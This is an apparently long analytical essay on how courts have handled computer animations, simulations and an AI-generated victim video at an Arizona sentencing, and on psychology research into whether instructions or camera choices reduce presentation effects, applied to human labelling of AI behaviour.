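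What a party must prove depends on the classification. For an animation, a witness must confirm that the images match the testimony, and the other side can cross-examine that witness. For a simulation, the party must also show that the data and the scientific principles in the program are sound. A truck travelling at 20 metres per second stops in about 29 metres if its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second, and in 40 metres if they slow it by only 5. The braking rate chosen for a simulation could therefore determine whether the truck hits someone 35 metres away, but jurors would see only the truck's motion, not the assumed rate.

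Early courts were less strict. In People v. McHugh (1984), a New York defendant charged over the deaths of four teenage friends in a crash wanted to show jurors a 90-second computer reenactment of it. Prosecutors asked for a hearing on whether the program was scientifically reliable. The judge refused, reasoning that the reenactment was more like a chart than a scientific device and that it was "of no importance" whether a person or a computer had drawn it. The defence still had to give prosecutors a copy of the program.

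The New Mexico Court of Appeals later limited this view in *State v. Tollardo* (2003). An FBI examiner had used a computer to test whether a gunman standing in one place could have fired three quick shots into two men. He moved digital figures around until the dotted line through each wound met the muzzle of the gun, and concluded that it was possible. Prosecutors called the images visual aids.

Judge Bustamante agreed that a computer is no more than "a drafting device" if the expert reached an opinion without it. But the examiner had used the images to reach his opinion, so the prosecution had to show that his method was valid. It succeeded, partly because the examiner had checked images from a program the film industry had developed against those from a more precise design program. The images were not a typical simulation either, since the software had not applied any laws of physics. Bustamante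 therefore asked more generally who or what had produced the opinion.

That question is more useful than the two labels because a reconstruction can contain both drawing and calculation. *Seeing Is Believing*, an article on courtroom graphics (not the experiment by Bennett and colleagues), describes a check that applies to both kinds. The party has to supply the mathematical model and its assumed facts, and the expert explains the opinion to the judge at a preliminary stage.

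### Commonwealth v. Serge

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered animations for the first time in *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006). In January 2001, Michael Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives, killed his wife Jennifer in their home by shooting her three times. He said she had attacked him with a knife, or else that he had been too drunk to intend to kill her. Prosecutors said he had used his police experience to fake a scene of self-defence by moving her body and putting a knife on the floor near it.

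The jury saw a 15-second animation in which Serge shoots his wife in the lower back and then through the heart as she kneels on the living-room floor. It traced the bullets' paths, and the view could rotate to show them from different sides. The animation illustrated the opinions of a pathologist, Gary Ross, and a state trooper, Brad Beach, who had reconstructed the scene. Over almost eleven months, an animation company built the room from police measurements, used stock models for the two people and revised its drafts until both experts were satisfied.

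Serge's lawyers argued that no evidence supported six of the details:

- Jennifer's kneeling position
- her left arm on the floor during the second shot
- the place where Serge stood
- his two-handed grip on the gun
- his combat-style crouch
- the knife, which appeared only in the last scene

The kneeling position had the best support. Ross testified that the first shot would have made the victim collapse to her knees, and that a graze on her cheek was consistent with falling onto her glasses from a height of 18 to 24 inches. The knife's placement matched the prosecution's claim that Serge had put it there afterwards. The court cited no particular wound or mark to support the grip or the crouch. It relied on the animation company's evidence that the poses stayed within the experts' findings, though nobody could guarantee that the poses were accurate.

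Those two details could have mattered because the man's intention was in dispute, and someone who crouches and steadies a gun with both hands looks as if he means to kill. The animators had to give him some posture, however little they knew about his real one. The court replied that no reconstruction can recover the position of every finger, and that the defence had been free to point out the guesses in cross-examination. That answer is reasonable for small details such as finger position, but less convincing for a posture that suggests intent.

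To decide whether the jury should have seen the animation, the court used a three-part test:

- A witness confirms that it fairly and accurately represents the evidence it is supposed to portray.
- It is relevant, meaning that it helps to make a disputed fact more or less probable.
- The danger of unfair prejudice does not outweigh its value as evidence.

Seven months before the trial, prosecutors asked for permission to show the animation, and the trial judge held a hearing. He told them to remove anything inflammatory and to let the defence see the animation in advance.

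On unfair prejudice, the Supreme Court gave weight to what the animation left out:

- sound
- facial expressions
- evocative or lifelike movement
- transitions between scenes that might suggest a story
- blood, wounds or other visible injury

Experiments only partly support this list. Most of the effect of gruesome photographs seems to come from having a picture at all, so an animation without blood may still sway jurors. The list also omits camera angle and playback speed. Later studies by Turner and colleagues and by Caruso and colleagues found that both can change how intentional an act looks, which was a central question in Serge's trial.

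Even a plain animation can make a strong impression. *Crime Seen* quotes a comment, apparently about the same animation, that seeing the victim shot in the back and then on her knees "brings it to life".

The judge instructed jurors about the animation twice, just before they watched it and again before they deliberated. He explained that it was an animation, not a simulation, so the computer had not generated any conclusions. He compared it to a witness sketching a series of drawings and flipping through them. He said it was only as good as the testimony behind it and told jurors not to "confuse art with reality". The jury convicted Serge of first-degree murder, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

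### Persuasive power and unequal means

The court held that a judge cannot exclude an animation just because it is persuasive. An animation may well make an expert more convincing, but its purpose is to help jurors understand the expert's opinion. The principle makes sense, because otherwise judges would have to exclude the clearest evidence first. But an animation can persuade people through the facts it conveys or through its format, and the three-part test gives a judge no way to measure how much each contributes.

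The court took some reassurance from Bennett and colleagues' study of simulations, which it first cited for the claim that animations have a negligible effect when they add no new information. That is close to what the study tested. In a later footnote, the court went further and stated that the underlying evidence determines the jury's decision and the animation only helps jurors understand it. An experiment about fault for a road accident can't support such a broad claim about murder trials. Kassin and Dunn had already found that animations could lead mock jurors to contradict the physical evidence.

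Serge also argued that the two sides had unequal resources. The animation cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while the budget for his entire publicly funded defence was $10,000. He had not raised this at trial, so the court did not decide the appeal on it, but four justices expressed conflicting views on the issue. Justice Newman, writing for the majority, thought that a judge may take unequal resources into account, but that the state has no duty to pay for a defence animation.

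Chief Justice Cappy, in a concurring opinion in *Commonwealth v. Serge*, thought judges would often need to fund the defence's own animation. He also wanted a stricter procedure in every criminal case, under which prosecutors would have to ask permission before trial to use an animation, the judge would preview it, and jurors would receive a limiting instruction. The majority recommended limiting instructions but declined to require them.

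Justice Castille (2006), in a separate opinion in *Commonwealth v. Serge*, doubted that the animation had been worth making, since testimony and diagrams could have given jurors an equivalent picture. He warned that being drawn by a computer doesn't make an animation neutral. The company that made this one had changed it until the prosecution's experts approved. He suggested that it might be wisest to exclude the animation if the defence can't afford an equivalent.

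Justice Eakin rejected this reasoning. He wrote that evidence is admissible because it is relevant, and that a defendant who needs an expert or an animation can ask the court for help under existing rules. His objection has merit, because excluding an accurate animation deprives jurors of a useful explanation. But the right to ask for money does little for defendants if judges seldom grant it, and the majority had just said that judges are not required to do so.

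### Reconstructions that courts excluded

In *Clark v. Cantrell*, Waller (2000) upheld a South Carolina trial judge's decision to exclude a computer animation because it contradicted testimony from the side that had made it. Annette Cantrell was speeding when she hit a car that was turning left across the road. Her animation made the other car appear to pull out when she was almost upon it, but her own expert testified that she could have seen it from farther back. The other car's starting position in the animation also did not match Cantrell's testimony.

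According to Waller, an animation must match the evidence of the party that presents it, but it does not have to agree with the other side's evidence. In a car accident case, it must also be technically correct on details such as distance, relative speed and path of travel. This standard assumes there is a witness account to compare the images with. When a video model makes a clip from a one-line prompt, there is often no such account, so an overseer would have nothing to check the clip's distances against.

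South Carolina also has a stricter test than other places. It requires that an exhibit's value to jurors substantially outweigh the danger that it will prejudice or mislead them.

- Federal courts, Texas and Oklahoma: allow it unless D ≫ V.
- Pennsylvania: allow it unless D > V.
- South Carolina: allow it only if V ≫ D.

If an animation is slightly more helpful than dangerous, only South Carolina would exclude it. If it is slightly more dangerous than helpful, Pennsylvania would exclude it too, but the other courts would still admit it. Judges don't put numbers on helpfulness or danger, so these differences probably matter only in close cases.

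The Oklahoma case Dunkle v. State (2006) shows the risk of using an animation with too little evidence behind it. Laura Dunkle's fiancé, Gary White, died of a single gunshot to the chest outside their home. She said he had shot himself, or the gun had gone off while she was trying to stop him. A prosecution expert presented four animations. Three were supposed to show Dunkle's versions of events, and the fourth showed her shooting White as he stood with his arms at his sides. The prosecutor told jurors that only the fourth fitted the evidence.

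Presiding Judge Chapel found that the animations should have been kept from the jury. Nobody had recovered the bullet, and it had hit no other solid surface, so its path through White's body did not show where or how he had been standing. The expert had taken the position of the body on the ground and tipped it upright. Chapel considered the first animation the most misleading. It showed White holding the gun a foot from his own chest while Dunkle looked on, although she had never said this happened, and it made her account look ridiculous.

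Six years earlier, in Harris v. State, the same court had approved a reconstruction of a shooting inside a vehicle. The bullets had passed through the victim and into the seat and side panels, which established his position. The two reconstructions used similar technology for a similar purpose but relied on very different amounts of data.

Dunkle's lawyer had cross-examined the expert thoroughly, but Chapel did not think this had undone the damage, especially since jurors had received no instruction about the animations. The court reversed her conviction, partly because of the animations and partly because prosecutors had used improper evidence about her character. It then wrote a standard instruction for Oklahoma judges to give whenever jurors see a reenactment. The instruction is needed because, according to a separate opinion in *Harris v. State*, courts can't assume jurors will know without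 being told that a reenactment reflects one party's view.

### A viewpoint that a judge refused

The Texas trial in *Pugh v. State* came close to a direct comparison of camera angles. Allen Pugh drove his truck over William Delorme. He said that Delorme had lunged at his window with a knife. A police expert made four animations of the collision, showing it from above, from two different angles at a distance and from the driver's seat. The judge excluded only the driver's view, because it could "get very subjective" about what someone inside the truck could see (Newell, 2022).

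The appeal concerned the three other views, and the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals unanimously approved them. Britt Houston Lindsey, who argued the case for the prosecution, describes it in *The new drawing board and Pugh v. State* (Lindsey, 2022). Lindsey conceded that the judge was probably right about the driver's view, and reports that the appeal court also saw a significant danger in it.

In Robert Murtha's trial, by contrast, a Connecticut judge allowed a view from just behind the police officer. The two decisions are compatible because a first-person view needs a witness who can testify to what it shows. Murtha could testify to what he thought he had seen, and his animation illustrated that testimony. The expert in Pugh's case had tyre tracks, an autopsy report and acceleration tests, none of which showed what the driver saw.

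In the three approved animations, Delorme was a rigid, featureless figure who stood still with empty hands. Pugh objected that this contradicted his account of the knife. Newell regarded the figure as a marker for Delorme's position that conveyed nothing about his behaviour, and Lindsey adds that showing a knife would have introduced speculation. Both points are fair, but a figure must be shown either with or without a knife, and some jurors may have taken the empty hands as a fact. A plain cross on the ground would have marked Delorme's position without suggesting whether he held a knife.

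The same court had earlier dealt with a much more elaborate animation, which showed a shootout involving at least four people. Many of its details differed from the testimony or were made up, in part because the computer had run short of memory, Lindsey writes. The Texas courts treated the animation as pure speculation. In Sommervold v. Grevlos, South Dakota judges upheld the exclusion of an animation of a bicycle collision because its speeds, street lights and location did not match what witnesses had said.

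### Federal Rule of Evidence 107

The cases so far all come from state courts. Federal courts have had a written rule for illustrative aids, Rule 107, since December 2024. The committee that oversees federal court rules approved it unanimously in June 2023, according to the Judicial Conference of the United States' *Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2023).

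Under *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a judge may allow an illustrative aid if its usefulness "in assisting comprehension" is not substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion, misleading the jury and wasting time. The judge weighs the aid's usefulness rather than its value as proof, because an illustrative aid is not evidence. If the dangers are too great, the judge can order changes to the aid instead of banning it.

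Jurors may take an aid into the jury room only if all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The drafters worried that jurors who studied an aid without the witness present might give that witness's testimony too much weight or misunderstand the aid's purpose. If the aid does go to the jury room, the judge must, on request, tell jurors that it can't prove any fact. Parties must also put the aid in the court record when practicable, which lets an appeal court see what the jury saw.

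Overseers usually work under the opposite condition, with the clip on screen while they decide.

Unlike the state cases, the federal rule classifies an exhibit by its purpose, not by how a computer made it. Its drafters list computer simulations among the possible illustrative aids. If an engineer played a simulation of a braking truck to help jurors follow the testimony, Rule 107 would apply. If the engineer offered the same simulation as proof that the truck could not have stopped, it would have to meet the stricter rules for evidence. A proposed Rule 707 would add requirements to those rules for some machine-generated material. Pennsylvania's judges used the term "demonstrative evidence" for the animation in Serge, whereas the federal drafters prefer to keep it for exhibits that prove a disputed fact.

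An early draft of the rule would have required lawyers to give notice of their aids. According to its records, published by the U.S. Courts, the committee dropped this requirement because lawyers objected that they create some aids on the spot, and that advance notice of others would reveal how they planned to open or close their case. Individual judges now decide whether to require notice. This flexibility suits a sketch on a flip chart but is riskier for a complex animation, which the other side may need weeks to check.

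Glover, Patel and Yu (2025) report in *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* that at least 18 decisions had addressed Rule 107 by September 2025. In Heil v. Batie Cattle Co., a Nebraska judge refused to exclude an expert's computer images and animations because the rule permits such aids. A New York judge held that videos made from screenshots of two programs could serve as evidence if a party authenticated the screenshots, and as illustrative aids if not. In another case, the judge treated jurors' visits to prisons as illustrative aids.

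The appeal in Roland v. inMusic tested the limit on what jurors may take into the jury room. Jurors had taken in one side's chart of its patent claims, and the appeal court held that any mistake was harmless because the chart did not differ materially from evidence they had already received. That reasoning applies less well to an animation, because its format can influence jurors even when it adds no facts.

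Most of the decisions that Glover and colleagues describe concern charts, tables and similar material. Only one, Heil, concerns an animated reconstruction, so we still know little about how strictly federal judges will apply the rule to vivid videos.

### Practice outside the United States

English lawyers adopted computer displays much more slowly than American lawyers did, even as the cost fell in both countries. In Italy, prosecutors at the trial over Meredith Kercher's murder showed a 20-minute animation, whereas the one in Serge lasted 15 seconds.

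The Italian reconstruction had at least two of the features whose absence reassured the Pennsylvania court in Serge. The photographs between its scenes showed injuries, and the scenes told a story. It might well have failed the Pennsylvania test on accuracy too, because the forensic evidence was in dispute. A single trial can't establish what Italian law generally allows, but it shows that restraint like that in Serge is not universal.

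### The standards and their status

Binding rules apply only in the courts named, and trial judges have wide discretion in applying them. California's requirement for an instruction comes from People v. Caro (2019), as quoted by the legal research company Alexi.

| Standard | Risk it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that the method is valid if the computer helped to form the opinion | A faulty calculation looks like an established fact | Binding in New Mexico; other states apply a similar rule to simulations |
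| Match the testimony or data behind the images | Jurors believe details that no evidence supports | Binding in Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Oklahoma and California |
| Weigh usefulness against unfair prejudice | The images mislead jurors or stir emotion | Binding in federal courts and in the states above, with different thresholds |
| Leave out sound, facial expressions, lifelike movement, story-like transitions and injury | Emotion or drama replaces evidence | One court's reasons for approving the animation in Serge, not a general rule |
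| Refuse a first-person view that no witness can support | A guess about what someone saw looks like a fact | One trial judge's decision in Pugh |
| Show the reconstruction to the other side before trial | Opponents have no time to find mistakes | A factor for judges in South Carolina; recommended in Pennsylvania; up to the judge in federal courts |
| Tell jurors that they are watching one side's version | Jurors mistake it for a recording of the event | Binding in Oklahoma and California; recommended in Pennsylvania and South Carolina; available on request in federal courts |
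| Keep illustrative aids out of the jury room | Repeated viewing gives one witness too much weight | Binding in federal courts, except by consent or for good cause |
| Put the aid in the court record | An appeal court can't check what jurors saw | Binding in federal courts when practicable |
| Consider whether the other side can afford a reply | Jurors see only one version in moving images | Not binding: the Pennsylvania justices discussed it without having to decide it |

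## How have courts treated depictions made with generative AI?

Most of the older standards assume that a witness can vouch for what the images show. Generative AI makes it easy to produce a lifelike video of a person speaking, even when nobody can confirm that the real person would have spoken that way. The Arizona Court of Appeals ruled on a video of this kind in State v. Horcasitas in September 2026.

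### A victim recreated for the sentencing

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a confrontation at a traffic light in 2021. A jury rejected Horcasitas's claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*).

Before a judge sentences an offender, the victim's family can describe the person they lost and the harm the crime did to them. Arizona law gives them a lot of freedom in how they do this, according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025). Martinson's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* (2025) reports that nearly 50 people wrote to the judge on Pelkey's behalf and ten spoke in court. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, then played an AI-generated video.

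The video combined real footage of Pelkey with an AI-generated likeness that spoke in a copy of his voice. Wales wrote the script. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion at length, the likeness introduced itself as a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI" and called the video "a true representation" of who he had been. It told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness and said the two men could have been friends in another life.

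Judge Todd Lang told the family, "I loved that AI." He said Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" seemed genuine to him and matched the character he had heard about that day. He added that the family had asked for the maximum sentence, but he hadn't heard Pelkey ask for it. He then imposed ten and a half years, the longest term available without aggravating factors, which prosecutors had not alleged. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

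PetaPixel printed a longer version of Lang's remarks, in which he told the family that they had let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". The last four words suggest he understood that the video expressed the family's view of Pelkey. Yet in the same remarks he treated the forgiveness as Pelkey's own. Apparently a person can know that someone else wrote a statement and still reason from it as though the figure on the screen had made it.

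### Why the appeals court vacated the sentence

Horcasitas's lawyer said he had received no advance notice of the video, WOKV reported. He didn't object when Wales played it, so the appeals court could intervene only for a fundamental error, which is harder for a defendant to prove. On appeal, Horcasitas argued that the lifelike recreation gave the words undue emotional weight and an air of authority, and that this had a psychological effect on the judge.

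The prosecutors replied that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to her brother, Pelkey, it reflected what she believed he would have said, and its message was consistent with something he had written, which his brother read aloud in court. They and the family also argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from other videos that families show at sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

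On 30 September 2026, three appeals judges upheld the conviction but vacated the sentence and ordered a new sentencing hearing. They compared the AI video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, used in an earlier case, State v. Rose. The Arizona Supreme Court had allowed those photographs, though they came close to the limit of what was fair. The appeals judges wrote that the video "crossed that line".

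The photographs were emotional too, so emotion can't be the whole difference. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the judges said the photographs had captured a real moment, whereas the video did not reflect actual events. It came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges did not object to the real footage of Pelkey in the same video, which could presumably also move a judge. The phrase "undue emotional weight" comes from Horcasitas's argument, though some coverage attributes it to the court. The judges relied more on reliability and on whose statement the video appeared to be.

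The appeals judges thought the video removed the "interpretive distance" between the family's belief and Pelkey's own voice. If a sister instead tells a judge what she thinks her brother would have wanted, the judge can ask how well she knew him and whether she might be describing him as she wishes to remember him.

The judges also rejected the argument that disclosing the use of AI was enough. The figure had said at the start that it was made with AI, but the judges pointed to its claim to be a true representation of Pelkey and wrote that "No disclaimer could cure that error." Lang could learn from the disclosure how the family had made the picture and voice, but not that Pelkey had never said the words. The "true representation" line encouraged him to believe that they expressed Pelkey's views anyway.

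In Commonwealth v. Serge, by contrast, the judge warned jurors about the animation and directed them to the testimony of two experts, whom the defence could question. A similar warning in Arizona would have directed Lang to Wales, who could only have explained why she believed her brother would forgive.

### The family's side

Wales has said she meant to sway the judge. She told Gault that nobody leaves a cinema complaining that a film was too powerful, and that it is hard to convey 37 years of life in a two-hour hearing. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), she said she wanted to "humanize Chris". She also stressed that she made the video after the guilty verdict and that no juror saw it.

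These points are reasonable, since a victim's statement is supposed to make a judge understand a loss, and a dry summary of Pelkey's life could have misrepresented it in another way. But the same points support using the real footage at least as well as they support using the synthetic speech. A home video of Pelkey laughing would help a judge see him as a person without attributing to him an opinion about the sentence.

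Wales also compared the suspicion of AI video with the early suspicion of photography, which took about fifteen years and several landmark cases to win acceptance in American courts. The comparison works for some uses of AI, but courts accepted photographs partly because witnesses could confirm that they showed what had been in front of the camera. Nobody can confirm in that way what Pelkey would have said, and better picture quality would not change that and would probably make the problem worse.

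Jessica Gattuso, the lawyer for Pelkey's family at the hearing, was hesitant when Wales told her about the video the night before, but she changed her mind after watching it. She said in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) that she knew it would affect everyone in the room because it was a message of forgiveness. She was right about the judge, but the video's ability to affect everyone in the room was also the risk.

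### How much did the video change the sentence?

The appeals judges acknowledged that the record does not show exactly how the video affected Lang's decision, but they found "no question it played a role", mainly because he had said so much about it. Wales counters that Lang mentioned the video once in about half an hour of speaking, although Bot Mutiny notes that the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times.

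We can narrow the possibilities a little. If S is the sentence Lang would have imposed without the video, then

effect of the video = 10.5 − S.

Lang imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years, so the video can't have shortened it, despite its message of forgiveness. The video added a year and a half if he would otherwise have followed the prosecutors' recommendation, three and a half years if he would have followed the defence's, and nothing if the speeches and letters had already persuaded him to impose the maximum.

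The video could have lengthened the sentence, despite its plea for forgiveness, by making Pelkey more likeable and his death seem a greater loss. Similarly, in a labelling project, a scenario that a developer adds to make a robot look harmless might make the robot's victim more sympathetic. But Lang may have praised the video simply out of kindness to the family. His praise is weak evidence that it influenced him, just as Bennett and colleagues' jurors were poor judges of whether the simulations had swayed them.

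The new hearing will be unusually close to a test of format. Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same script aloud herself, before the same judge. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. Even so, comparing the two sentences won't isolate the video's effect. Lang might change the sentence because he knows a higher court objected to the first one, or keep it because the video he saw still influences him.

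Courts usually rely on a judge to protect jurors from misleading exhibits, but here the judge, Lang, was the viewer. He had legal training and knew that AI had produced the video, yet he still called its message genuine. One case can't establish whether judges are generally as easy to sway as jurors, but it suggests that developers shouldn't treat expertise, or a label reading "AI-generated", as sufficient protection for people overseeing AI.

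### Proposed Federal Rule 707

Rule-makers for the federal courts have focused instead on machine-generated conclusions presented in court without an expert to explain them. In August 2025, they published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment.

The proposal would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The party would have to meet the tests that Rule 702 sets for human experts. The evidence must help the fact-finder, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods that were reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

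Suppose a company offers a simulation like the earlier one of a braking truck to prove that the truck could not have stopped in time. Under Rule 707, the company would have to justify the assumed braking rate and the program, rather than just play the video for jurors, even though no engineer was testifying.

The proposal would cover only some reconstructions:

| Depiction | Would Rule 707 apply? |
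|---|---|
| A simulation offered as proof, with no expert | Yes |
| The same simulation, presented by an engineer as the basis for an opinion | No, because Rule 702 already applies to the engineer |
| An animation that only illustrates a witness's account | No, because the machine has reached no conclusion |
| A simulation used only as an illustrative aid | No, because Rule 107 applies |
| A crash video generated from a short prompt and offered, with no expert, as proof of how the crash happened | Probably, and it would probably fail |
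| A fake video passed off as a real recording | No, because the dispute is about whether it is authentic |
| A victim's likeness shown at a sentencing hearing | No, because most federal evidence rules don't apply at sentencing |

The prompted crash video would probably fail because it would show a plausible crash rather than a calculated one. A video model might show a truck stopping in 30 metres because trucks in its training footage tended to stop at about that point in the frame. The party offering the video would have no braking rate to defend, and possibly no way to find out why the truck stopped where it did.

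The Department of Justice opposed the proposal because it considered Rule 702 already adequate. Other critics feared that a rule explaining how to use machine evidence without an expert might encourage lawyers to leave the expert out, and opponents can't cross-examine a program. It is also hard to distinguish simple instruments from machines that need scrutiny.

In May 2026 the committee responsible for the evidence rules decided not to advance the proposal, and in June it went back for further study. Judges therefore still assess generated reconstructions under the general rules on relevance, expert opinion, authenticity and unfair prejudice. The objections were mostly about whether a separate rule was the right remedy, and few people would argue that a conclusion needs less support when it comes from a machine.

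### Who is speaking, and how do they know?

Under the older test, an animation must match the account of the person behind it. Wales's video would arguably have passed, because she wrote the script and could have confirmed that the finished video expressed what she believed. The Arizona judges objected because the video presented her belief as her brother's statement. The older test does not check whether a depiction misleads people about whose account it presents.

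Their second concern was that nobody could vouch for the content. Experts in Serge could use wounds and measurements to defend the depicted path of a bullet, but only Pelkey could have said whether he forgave the man who shot him. His own writings and his family's memories gave some support to the general message, but not to a particular speech addressed to Horcasitas.

Generated scenarios for AI oversight can easily raise both problems. Suppose a video model turns the delivery robot's near miss into a clip in which the pedestrian faces the camera and says, "I thought it was going to hit me." The log records a gap of 40 centimetres but not what she thought. An overseer might treat her words as testimony, though they are a guess that came from the model or from whoever wrote the prompt. An "AI-generated" tag would not show that the line had no basis in the log.

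The same thing could happen when a language model writes the robot's account. If it writes "I saw her and slowed down to give her room", the overseer may credit the robot with an intention that nobody has found in its software. A written summary that attributed the guess to its author would leave more room for doubt, much as Wales's own statement would have in court.

The comparison has limits. Horcasitas could lose years of his freedom because of one judgment, so the court had good reason to be strict about a single video. A labelling project may want overseers to consider invented people and events, and many of its scenarios have no real counterpart to misrepresent. If the developer stipulates that the pedestrian was frightened, her saying so is part of the scenario. The Arizona ruling is most relevant when the label is meant to be about something that really happened, or about what a real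 system would do, and the generated speech fills a gap in the evidence.

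## What reduces format effects, and how can a labelling project measure them?

The Arizona judges thought that no disclaimer could have offset the influence of the AI video of Christopher Pelkey. Courts usually presume, however, that jurors follow a judge's instructions, including an instruction to disregard something they have just heard. Psychologists have tested that presumption for decades, and their results are the best available guide to whether people can set aside an influence once someone has pointed it out.

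### Telling people to disregard something

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that inadmissible evidence still moved mock jurors' verdicts after a judge had told them to ignore it. Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes the 2006 paper's description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". It also quotes Justice Jackson of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1949 that practising lawyers knew the courts' faith in such instructions was "unmitigated fiction".

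The instruction can have the opposite effect. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007) report in *Criminological Highlights* that the combined studies provide some evidence that jurors give more weight to information they are supposed to ignore when the judge draws attention to it. In research at the University of Chicago in the 1950s, mock jurors awarded more money when a judge told them to disregard the defendant's insurance than when nobody objected to the mention of it.

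Telling people why they should ignore something can help, depending on the reason. Jurors complied more with instructions to disregard evidence when the judge called it unreliable or irrelevant, and less when the judge cited an unexplained technicality or said the police had obtained it illegally. They seem reluctant to ignore anything they think is informative. An overseer might therefore ignore a clip's stormy sky more readily after learning the video model made it up.

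*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) compared four kinds of instruction. Online participants heard an ambiguous theft case, and some also heard an illegal wiretap in which the defendant admitted taking the money. The table converts the published odds into approximate shares of guilty votes.

| What participants heard | Guilty votes |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
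| Wiretap, with no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, with an order to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, with an explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, with a request to make an effort, because disregarding it is difficult | 75% |
| Wiretap, with a 50-cent bonus for matching the majority who never heard it | 75% |

The plain order removed about a third of the 38-point effect, and the best two methods removed about half. Engel and colleagues also tested evidence of an earlier conviction, which did not affect verdicts. In that case, the request to make an effort lowered guilty votes to about 40 percent, compared with 56 percent among people who had heard nothing about a conviction. The drop isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but it illustrates the risk that overseers may overcorrect if a project warns them about a bias they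 don't have.

More elaborate instructions have not done much better. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) tested a package that added four things to the judge's instruction: a lawyer questioned why the other side had raised the evidence, the judge explained why it was a poor guide to guilt, jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence, and they wrote advice for future jurors. Among 624 people, the odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the instruction alone as with the whole package. That result is significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.049), which ignores differences opposite to the predicted direction. The inadmissible evidence had not detectably raised convictions, so the package may simply have made people more lenient.

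Some instructions fail because people hardly notice them. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation*, a judge's warning had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. When participants summarised the judge's instructions, 6.5 percent mentioned the warning, and 25 percent said they didn't remember it. A sentence about camera angles deep in a labelling guide could easily be just as ineffective.

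### Warnings about the format

Most of these experiments asked people to ignore a fact. The closest test of a warning about presentation is in *Videotaped Interrogations and Confessions*, by Lassiter, Geers and colleagues. They showed 205 people a three-hour reconstruction of a real manslaughter trial, which included a 30-minute videotaped confession. For some viewers the camera faced the suspect, as in most police recordings. For others it showed the suspect and the detective equally, in profile. Of the viewers who saw the camera facing the suspect, 31 percent chose to convict, compared with 15 percent of those who saw both people in profile.

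The judge explicitly told some participants not to let the camera's position affect their evaluation. Lassiter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect and concluded that the instructions had failed. But the gap between the two views was 26 points without any instruction (38 percent against 11) and 12 points with the explicit warning (24 percent against 11). The groups were too small to tell whether the warning had halved the effect or done nothing.

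The gap was 5 points when the warning came before the confession and 23 points when it came at the end of the trial. Each of those groups had only 15 to 22 people, so chance could explain the difference. But the result fits the idea that a camera angle influences people mostly while they are watching, and a labelling project can put its warning first without extra work.

A warning that also explained the direction and size of the camera's effect worked better in a later experiment. It made mock jurors more lenient towards suspects whose staged confessions were false, but not towards those whose confessions were true. A good correction should make this distinction, because an instruction that lowers every rating equally would only replace one bias with another.

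Asking people to be more careful is less promising. Lassiter and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some participants expected to justify their judgment to a local judge. These participants followed the confession more closely, but the camera angle still affected their judgments. Among people who saw the video focused on the suspect, 75 percent thought he had confessed voluntarily, compared with 42 percent of those who saw both the suspect and his interrogator.

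Moving the camera worked better than any of this. Profile views produced judgments similar to those of people who read a transcript or listened to a recording. New Zealand's police adopted the profile view as national policy in the early 1990s, based on a single study.

### Rival versions and training

Courts also rely on the other side to answer a misleading exhibit. In *Commonwealth v. Serge*, Chief Justice Cappy wanted judges to consider whether a defence animation would offset the prejudice from the prosecution's. The experiments give this idea mixed support. Showing a video at normal speed as well as in slow motion weakened the effect of slow motion without removing it. But in Kassin and Dunn's experiment, animations of both sides' theories led mock jurors to contradict the physical evidence more often.

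The difference may arise because a normal-speed video restores the true timing, whereas a rival animation adds another guess. If so, a second camera angle on the same logged near miss should help an overseer more than a second clip generated by a video model from the same prompt. Nobody has tested this on people who label AI behaviour.

There is little direct evidence that training reduces format effects. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave people lessons that changed how they labelled paths in a delivery game, but the lessons taught them what to value. No study covered here trained overseers to resist the influence of a camera angle or a photorealistic picture.

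### Correcting the numbers afterwards

A project can also leave the labellers alone and adjust their answers. Chatbot rankings do this by adding style terms to the ranking formula, like the format term in the choice model described earlier. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) gives the question behind the adjustment: "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" It measures the difference in length as

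(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so 300 words against 100 counts as 0.5, while 1,100 against 900 counts as 0.1. An extra 200 words matters less when both answers are already long.

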